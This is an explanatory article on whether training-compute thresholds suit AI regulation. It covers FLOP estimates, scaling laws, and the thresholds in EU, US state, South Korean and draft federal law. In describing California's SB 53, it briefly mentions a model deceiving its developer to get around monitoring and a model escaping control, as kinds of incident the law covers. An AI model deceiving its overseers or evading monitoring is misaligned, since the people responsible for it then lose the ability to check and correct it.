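# Are compute thresholds a sound basis for regulating general AI?

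## What is a compute threshold?

A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a legal rule applies. In AI law, the amount is usually the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the best-known thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 25 or 26 zeros). A developer who crosses a threshold may have to notify a regulator or test the model for dangerous abilities, and under some proposals would have to stop training. Supporters think the count is the best early sign of a powerful model available to regulators. Critics think it measures the wrong thing, at least if the worry is general AI, meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual task a person can.

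### Training a model and running it

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed pattern of calculation that uses them, called the architecture. Training finds good values for the parameters. In rough outline, the software that trains a language model feeds it a stretch of text, and the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

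That long first stage is called pretraining. Developers follow it with post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and, increasingly, uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve its reasoning and coding. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed while people run the model, which is called inference. Both training and inference use compute, but the thresholds discussed here count training compute.

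### FLOP and FLOP per second

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The total for a training run is given in FLOP, whereas chip speed is measured in FLOP per second.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. In a week at that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Running continuously at top speed, it would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^26. A slower machine would also reach that total if it ran for long enough. A rule about total FLOP therefore restricts what people do with their computers, rather than which computers they may have, as a rule about speed would.

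People often confuse the total number of operations with the number per second, partly because "FLOPs" can mean either. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on a family of language models, uses "FLOPs" for the total that went into training the largest model and "TFLOPs" for the trillions of operations each chip performed per second. A forum post titled *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"* prompted an example of the confusion, in which someone in an online chat had apparently compared the speed of the human brain with the training total of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as if both were the same kind of quantity. One commenter pointed out that the fastest supercomputer in the world managed about 10^18 FLOP per second, so nobody could have trained GPT-3 at 10^23 FLOP per second, aKfigure that was actually the total for training.

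### Six operations per parameter per token

How does anyone know the total for a training run? There is a rule of thumb, and it is short enough to do on paper:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain where the 6 comes from in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. To make a prediction, the computer does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter. Working backwards from the error to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter for each token.

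Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 4.05 × 10^11 parameters by 1.56 × 10^13 tokens, and then by six, gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta reports. This rule leaves out some computation, notably the extra work of relating the tokens of a long text to one another. Erben and colleagues did the detailed calculation for this model and got 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%.

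Many newer models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only part of the network works on any given token, and the formula counts only the parameters in that active part. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts this way too and calls the formula the standard approximation. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, therefore takes about as much compute per token to train as an ordinary model with 50 billion. This means that parameter counts in press releases can be badly misleading about training compute.

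Another way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of chips by the speed each actually achieves and by the length of the run. Meta used up to 16,384 chips, each achieving about 400 trillion FLOP per second during the main stage. Together, that many chips perform about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and at that rate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes a little over two months. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A difference of that size is tolerable at this scale, except for a developer very close to the threshold.

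The same arithmetic shows how cheap running a model is beside training it. Inference needs only the first two operations per parameter, so each token costs the 405-billion-parameter model about 8 × 10^11 FLOP, and a thousand-token answer about 8 × 10^14. Meta would have to produce some 47 billion such answers before it had spent as much on running the model as on training it. (A popular model may well get there. No single user will.)

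### What a factor of ten means

10^26 operations is ten times as much compute as 10^25. Reaching it takes ten times as many chips, the same chips running for ten times as long, or some combination of more chips, more time and faster chips. Meta's 3.8 × 10^25 is nearly four times the legal threshold of 10^25 and well under half of the one set at 10^26.

Each of the following four models took very roughly ten times as much compute to train as the one before. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, according to a table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and Google's PaLM, two years later, took 2.5 × 10^24. The large Llama 3 model of 2024 took 3.8 × 10^25. For Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10^26 and lists it as the largest known run. Developers seldom publish their totals, so larger runs may well exist.

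According to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold roughly every 17 months. The cost of training has risen more slowly, by about 3.5 times a year, because chips keep providing more computing for the money. A tenfold increase in compute over 17 months therefore comes with about a sixfold increase in cost. A fixed threshold that only the largest companies can reach in one year will be within reach of many others a few years later.

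### Scaling laws

The amount of computing matters to regulators because it is linked to what a model can do. The link is the scaling law, under which a model's prediction error falls by a predictable amount as developers increase computing, data and model size together.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the idea its best-known early form. They trained many language models, from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, and measured the "loss" of each, which is a score for how badly it predicts text it has not met before. Roughly, the loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Plotted against computing, the losses fell along a smooth curve, a power law:

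loss ∝ 1 / (training compute)^0.05

The exponent is tiny, so the loss falls slowly as computing increases. Ten times the computing multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 2.0, which in the units used here corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 13.5% on a typical guess. After a tenfold increase in computing, the loss is 1.78 and the probability is about 17%. This gain is small for so much more computing, but it is dependable, and gains in prediction tend to bring gains in other abilities.

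The relationship between training compute and performance is dependable enough for developers to plan with. Before training its largest model, Meta trained a series of small ones, none using more than 10^22 FLOP. It used these, with some help from its older Llama 2 models, to forecast the largest model's score on a set of multiple-choice science questions. The forecast was only slightly too low, even though the largest model used several thousand times as much compute as any of the small ones.

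Two cautions about scaling laws matter for the critics' arguments. The first is that a scaling law describes a particular way of building and training models, so the curve changes when the method does. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with more compute should use most of it for a bigger model and little for extra data. Two years later, DeepMind researchers trained over 400 models to check this, and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To demonstrate this, they used the same amount of compute as an existing 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, to train a model a quarter of the size on four times the data. The smaller model, Chinchilla, beat Gopher across a large range of tests. No compute threshold could distinguish the two models, because their training compute was practically the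 same even though Chinchilla was clearly better.

The other caution is that the classic scaling laws cover only pretraining. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, still calls loss an excellent research tool. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss describes the model after pretraining and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later. Much of what makes a current model useful at science or programming comes from that later stage.

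### Trigger, ceiling and hardware limit

People who argue about "compute thresholds" are often arguing about different rules. There are at least three, and a hypothetical law for each helps to tell them apart.

A compute threshold that serves as a trigger imposes duties on companies that exceed it. For example, a law might require any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to tell the regulator beforehand and hand over the results of its safety tests. The company may still train the model.

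A compute ceiling bans training any model with more than a set amount of compute. If the ceiling were 10^27 FLOP, a company could not train a model above that limit, however good its safety tests were.

A hardware limit applies to machines rather than to training runs. An example would be the rule *nobody may own chips with a combined speed above 10^18 FLOP per second without a licence*. That is the combined top speed of about a thousand Nvidia H100s, the chips that Meta used. The owner would need the licence even if the chips were used only to forecast the weather. Heim and Koessler note that a 2023 US executive order included a similar rule, a duty to report large computing clusters, and that such a threshold applies to the "mere possession" of the equipment. A hardware limit also restricts training indirectly, since a thousand H100s running at top speed for a year can perform at most about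 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

An objection may apply more strongly to some of these rules than to others. One objection is that training compute is a crude measure of danger. Heim and Koessler agree, calling it "an imperfect proxy for risk", but they still favour triggers. They want the threshold to be an "initial filter" that picks out models for a closer look, after which the regulator can exempt the harmless ones. The objection is much stronger against a ceiling, because there is no closer look and a crude measure would ban some harmless models.

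Or suppose somebody builds a dangerous system using far less compute than the threshold. A single case like this defeats a ceiling meant only to prevent such systems from existing. A trigger meant to inform the government about what the biggest developers are doing would miss this system, but would still provide most of the information it was designed to collect.

The fear that inspectors will take an interest in a researcher's own computer applies mainly to hardware limits and very low ceilings. It is a weak objection to a trigger at 10^26 FLOP, which is far more computation than a home computer could do in a year. Opponents of a trigger can reasonably worry that governments will later turn it into a ceiling or keep lowering it. Evidence about how AI works won't settle that worry, because it is a prediction about politics.

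### General AI and the argument against thresholds

General AI, often called AGI, means AI that can do practically any intellectual task that a person can. It is easily confused with "general-purpose AI" in European law, a much lower bar that covers models able to do a wide range of different tasks competently. Many of those models are already on sale. The definition of general AI concerns only ability and doesn't mention language models, large data centres or a number of FLOP. The critics' objections start from this omission.

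They argue that general AI depends on a new idea about how to build minds, which more computing power will not supply. Somebody could find that idea without a large computer, then build general AI with computing power far below today's thresholds. They conclude that compute rules would fail to stop general AI unless governments set the thresholds so low that they also covered research on ordinary computers.

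## Which laws and proposals use one?

Five enacted laws use a training-compute threshold. Those of the European Union, California and South Korea are in force, and the first duties under New York's and Illinois's laws begin on 1 January 2027. All five use the threshold to trigger reporting, publication or assessment duties, and none prohibits training above it. The table also includes two rules that no longer have legal effect but shaped the later ones, and one federal draft.

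| Rule | Threshold (training FLOP) | What crossing it brings | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice to the European Commission; duty to assess and reduce systemic risks | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, plus a training cost above $100 million | Safety plan, means of shutting the model down, audits | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
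| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; above $500 million in revenue, a public safety framework too | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much as in California, with faster incident reports and a filing with the state | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Much as in New York, plus yearly independent audits | Enacted July 2026; filings from 2027, audits from 2028 |
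| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Risk management, user protection, reports to the government | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26, plus revenue above $50 million | Much as in the states, plus checks by licensed verifiers | Discussion draft, not introduced |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold. It puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk that a very capable model does harm on a large scale. Under Article 51, a model belongs to that class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Tests and benchmarks can establish this, but the Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

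A provider can rebut this presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The Commission can also place a model below the 10^25 threshold in the same class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The threshold therefore determines a model's initial classification and who has to argue for changing it.

According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after crossing the threshold. The provider must then assess and mitigate the systemic risks, among which the Commission counts loss of control over the model.

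In July 2025 the European Commission added two more thresholds in its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Under the first, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Providers of these models have lighter duties, such as complying with European copyright law. The guidelines' annex discusses models with about a billion parameters. By the six-operations rule, a model of that size reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion training tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.

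The other number applies to companies that modify another company's model. Without some limit, every firm that fine-tuned a large model for its own customers might count as the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the largest Llama 3 model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. Hardly any fine-tuning uses close to that much compute, and a company that did use that much would only have to document its modification.

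### The executive order and the vetoed bill

The 10^26 FLOP threshold used in the United States comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report to the federal government on models above that threshold, and set a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the 10^26 figure is still used. The law firm McDermott notes in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* that the Illinois threshold matches the order's, and California and New York use it as well.

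California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Their developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and, later, yearly audits. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill was by far the strictest to reach a governor's desk, but even it would not have forbidden training above the threshold.

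Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, which a California Assembly analysis quotes, he said he would not settle for a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The trade association CCIA wrote in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that he vetoed the bill because it was too broad and not properly based on risk.

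That objection is close to the critics' complaint about compute thresholds. Yet a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. In between, he convened a working group of experts, and SB 53 follows its recommendations. Its duties are also much lighter than the earlier bill's, and a crude measure is easier to accept when developers who exceed it have to publish a report.

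### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". It sorts developers of these models into two tiers.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report need only give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on those uses, and a way to contact the developer. The developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Such incidents include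 a loss of control that injures somebody, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies. A developer of that size, called a "large frontier developer", must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it tests for catastrophic risk, protects its unreleased models from theft and decides whether to deploy. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, because a model helps someone with weapons, commits a crime without human supervision or escapes control. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments in each transparency report and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from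 models they use internally.

The law doesn't prescribe a particular test or a minimum score. But a large developer must comply with the framework it has written, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. These fines apply only to large developers, so a start-up with little revenue that trained a model above 10^26 operations would have the basic duties but wouldn't face the law's civil penalties.

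New York reached nearly the same result after more revisions. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. This version also relied more heavily on computing costs. An earlier text, the New York State Senate's *S. 6953-A*, defined a "large developer" as one that had spent over $100 million on compute for training frontier models, including at least one that cost more than $5 million.

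New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

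The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, does not ban risky releases. Much of it repeats the California text word for word, and the differences are mostly in administration. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, universities in the state are exempt for academic research, and large developers must file a statement of who they are and who owns them.

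Illinois also copied most of this and added audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it is complying. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audits the most significant difference among the three laws, since neither California nor New York requires them.

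The four models from the previous section illustrate the factor of ten between Europe and America. GPT-3 and PaLM are above Europe's 10^23 threshold and below all the others. The largest Llama 3 model, at 3.8 × 10^25, is above the European systemic-risk threshold but would not count as a frontier model in California. Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26, is above every threshold in the table.

### South Korea

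South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The law firm Cooley, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), describes three groups of rules, of which only the one for "high-performance AI" depends on training compute. It applies to systems trained with a cumulative 10^26 FLOP or more. An operator of such a system may have to draw up a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life and report to the government. The other two groups cover generative AI and "high-impact" uses such as health care or loan screening.

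*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called South Korea's duties for frontier systems a world first. That may be true of single countries, but the European duties had applied since the previous August, although the Commission could not yet enforce them. Britain has no statutory threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists only a voluntary British code with "comparable benchmarks".

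### The federal drafts

No federal rule in the United States has used a training compute threshold to impose duties on developers since the executive order was revoked. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws and finds that it uses the same definition of a frontier model, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and would impose largely the same duties.

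The draft differs from the state laws in several ways. A company would need more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer, so the start-up in the California example would have no duties under the draft. Large developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" within a year of enactment and again every six months. The organization would check their compliance and, going further than the Illinois audit, judge whether their precautions were adequate. The draft would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. The Forum expects this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most.

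On 23 July the same two representatives and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill they had developed as part of the same framework. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that rise with the size of the developer. The larger draft had still not been introduced in December, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports. A new Congress begins on 3 January, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it.

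### What counts towards the total

California's 10^26 FLOP threshold counts the compute used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", and New York and Illinois use the same words. A model pretrained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then trained with another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning therefore crosses the threshold, but it would not if the law counted only pretraining. Including the later stages matters more every year because developers are putting more of their compute into them.

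The European and Korean rules also count cumulative compute. A recital to the AI Act (one of the explanatory notes at its front) includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the total. The American statutes don't mention synthetic data, but they count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer couldn't get below the threshold just by training in a different number format.

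The law is less clear when one company builds on another's model. A small firm might download an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tune it with 10^22. The combined total is well above California's threshold, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, and the small firm has used a tiny fraction of it. On the natural reading, the firm has none of a frontier developer's duties. The European one-third rule leads to much the same result more explicitly.

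Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, raises a similar problem, because it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used for the larger one. The earlier New York text defined "knowledge distillation", but the amended Act dropped the definition, and the California and Illinois laws don't have one. None of the thresholds counts inference compute. Ansari surveyed the European, federal and British rules and found that none of them attaches an obligation to inference.

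Applying a threshold requires calculating how much compute a model used. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) gives one method based on hardware and another based on architecture, which correspond to the two estimates in the previous section. The Korean guidelines also include a method based on hardware logs, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. SB 53 sets no method, so a developer close to 10^26 has some freedom to choose the estimate that suits it.

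### Who may change the number

Training compute grows so fast that a fixed threshold needs updating from time to time. The laws differ a good deal in how easy their thresholds are to update.

In Europe the Commission can change the threshold quickly by "delegated act", without reopening the AI Act, but so far it hasn't. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, noted that by the following April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, even though tens of models were about to cross the threshold. In South Korea the threshold is in the Enforcement Decree,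 which the government can amend without changing the Act it implements.

California moved away from letting state officials update the threshold. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update its definition of a covered model every year by regulation. An early version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power, but the legislature removed it, according to a California Assembly analysis from September 2025. The legislature would now have to pass another law to change the threshold of 10^26 operations.

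SB 53 instead requires a yearly review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The aim is for the first two to keep covering models and developers at the frontier, and for the third to cover companies with ample resources. The department took public comments until June 2026.

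The department has to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and follow a federal definition as far as it suits the purposes of SB 53. It must also take account of input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. The remaining three criteria are about what makes a definition workable:

- **Early determination.** A developer should be able to tell, if possible before it starts to train or deploy a model, whether the law will apply.
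- **Simplicity.** Working out who is covered should be as uncomplicated as possible.
- **Outside verifiability.** People other than the developer should be able to check the answer.

Compute does very well on the first criterion, because a company that has planned its model and training data can calculate the total before training starts, whereas nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists. Compute is also fairly simple to measure, at least for a company that trains its own model from scratch. It is harder for outsiders to verify, since they usually have to estimate the total. Revenue does well on all three criteria for a company with published accounts, but it provides no information about the model.

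These criteria would make it awkward for the department to recommend a definition based on ability alone, even if it decided that ability was what mattered, but they don't require it to keep compute in the definition. The law firm Orrick warns in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that nothing guarantees the thresholds will keep pace with changes in training techniques, and the legislature is free to ignore the department's recommendations.

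The other American laws and proposals have weaker versions of the same arrangement. New York's new AI office will recommend updates to the RAISE Act every year from 2028. It can also make rules to implement the Act and consider extra reporting requirements, but the Act gives it no express power to change the 10^26 threshold. In Illinois, yearly recommendations start in 2029. Under the Great American AI Act, the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2028.

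### Filing conditions and ceilings

The New York law bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but doesn't describe the model. The office has no power in that section to reject a statement because the model is too large. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Illinois has almost the same provision from January 2027. A developer that has met these requirements can train a model with any amount of compute in either state.

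California requires no filing of this kind, and SB 53 does not require developers to get permission before training. The Act could still restrict training indirectly. If a large developer's own framework promised to halt training when a model failed a safety test, breaking that promise would violate the Act. But the company would have set that limit itself, and the limit would depend on the test rather than on an amount of compute. In Europe, the Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but crossing the 10^25 threshold is not in itself a reason to do so.

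By December 2026, lawmakers were considering stronger measures. In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders suspending a model's training, use or release. The office would base its decisions on the danger it saw, whatever the model's size. A companion bill, SB 27, would let the office limit how much compute developers use for frontier AI research. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed an outright ban on superintelligent AI. None of the three proposals has become law.

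## Why regulate by training compute?

Regulators would struggle to find dangerous AI models early through testing alone, because developers publish thousands of models, careful testing is slow and expensive, and nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The laws in the previous section deal with this by counting the operations used to train a model. The fullest defences of that choice are the paper by Heim and Koessler and an article from the Institute for Law & AI by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Heim co-wrote both, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

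Proponents of compute thresholds make nearly the same six claims. Training compute rises with a model's abilities and risks. Developers can count it, they know the total before training ends, and outsiders can check it. A developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. Because compute is expensive, a threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler call the first claim the most important and perhaps the most controversial, and it needs the most evidence.

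### Counting, planning and checking

Compute is a single number that means the same thing on any hardware. Test scores are numbers too, but they date quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, because the best models all score so well that the test no longer separates them. Legal certainty is another reason to use a plain number. The law firm Cravath (2026) argues that a test with several qualitative parts would leave developers too unsure of whether it covered them, though it adds that lawmakers still have to choose the right number.

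Developers know roughly how much compute a large training run will use before it starts, because they book chips and set budgets in advance. This gives them time to arrange precautions that only help if they are in place during training. Security is one example, since a thief can copy a model's parameters as soon as they exist.

That advantage has shrunk a little, because a company may decide after pretraining to add a lot of reinforcement learning, and the laws count that compute too. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning at the time usually used about 1% as much, but that advice is now outdated. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

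The claim that outsiders can check the total is weaker than the other two. Pistillo and colleagues note that cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so they could tell a regulator how much compute a customer used without revealing the model's design or data. But a company that trains in its own data centres has no supplier with such records. Chip-hours also don't show whether the chips were training a model or running one. Pistillo and colleagues concede that the industry has no standard for measuring and reporting compute.

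Outsiders without access to those records have to estimate training compute. Epoch AI's staff have said that they have far less compute data for closed models, especially recent ones, and those are the models regulators care most about. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published by the news site Transformer soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, argues that it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then brazenly lying to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. That seems right for a run far above the threshold, but not for one so close that whether it crosses depends on which estimate is used.

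### Does compute track ability?

Heim and Koessler argue that compute tracks risk through three links. More compute lowers a model's loss, a lower loss tends to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risks, because people can misuse the model for worse things and will rely on it more. Each link is imperfect, which weakens the overall relationship. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, and each factor depended directly only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5. Heim and Koessler accept this and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

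Researchers have measured the connection between training compute and ability fairly well. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models did little better than guessing. Above that, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the gain was about 17 points, but the results varied much more. Newer models also beat older ones trained with the same compute. The comparison left out many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because Epoch had no compute estimates for them.

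A plain comparison like this can mislead, because the companies with the most chips may also have the best engineers, and bigger models tend to be newer. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these influences. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted an equation of this form:

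log-odds of the score = constant + b × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, after a correction for guessing. The period effect captures technical progress that all developers share. The company effect, or "secret sauce", captures whatever lets one firm get more out of the same compute than another. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

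They estimated b at 0.79, so a model that scores 50% would score about 69% if the same company had built it in the same period with ten times the compute. To divide the variation in scores among the factors, they measured how much each factor improves the equation's fit, averaged over every order in which the factors could be added. Across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32% of the variation, company effects for 14% and shared progress for about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rose to 45%.

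Compute was the largest factor Mertens and colleagues could identify, but it left more than half of the variation unexplained. Their finding that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier comes from a different calculation. They took the best model from the first year of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best from the last three quarters, GPT-4.5, and calculated how much each factor contributed to each model's predicted score. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Between the two models, the score rose from 30% to 85% and compute increased by a factor of about 5,000.

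That result depends on two models, and the compute figure for one of them, GPT-4.5, is doubtful. OpenAI has not published it. The study estimates about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which Epoch lists as the largest known training run. GPT-4.5 also performs much worse than the equation predicts for a model of that size, as it would if the compute estimate were too high.

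However, the conclusion holds even if GPT-4.5's compute was much lower than estimated. The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 to compute, which exceeds the total because GPT-4.5's own inefficiency offset part of the gain. If its compute was 5 × 10^26 and the rest of the equation is unchanged, compute's contribution falls to about 2.2, still far more than that of shared progress (0.7) or company know-how (0.3). They also repeated the analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from the same source, and compute remained the main driver at the frontier.

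Technique mattered much more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the smallest amount of compute that reached a modest score of 15% fell by a factor of 50, from about 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. Shared progress and company know-how contributed about equally to this reduction. With small developers included, the factor was close to 8,000. So compute is a decent guide to who will build the most capable model next, but it doesn't help much in predicting who will be able to match last year's.

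Another reason for caution is that the study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data didn't cover the compute they use while doing so. When the researchers added the ten reasoning models they had, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. Reasoning models have since taken over the frontier. Epoch AI reports that its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It notes that several things changed in those same months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more inference compute. The legal thresholds count compute used for reinforcement learning but not compute used for inference.

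It is also unclear how far compute and technique are separate causes. Epoch AI warned in February 2026 that estimates of software progress rest on dubious statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of them could change some results nearly tenfold. Some of the best techniques also work better in larger training runs. A method that helps only at large scale makes compute more important, even if a regression attributes the gain to the method.

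### What a correlation can justify

Training compute can sort models well on average and still put the ones that matter on the wrong side of a threshold. How often this happens depends on how widely models scatter around the trend, and Mertens and colleagues found that they scatter widely. After allowing for compute, company and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. According to the study's equation, two models from the same company with identical training compute could therefore score 50% and 22%.

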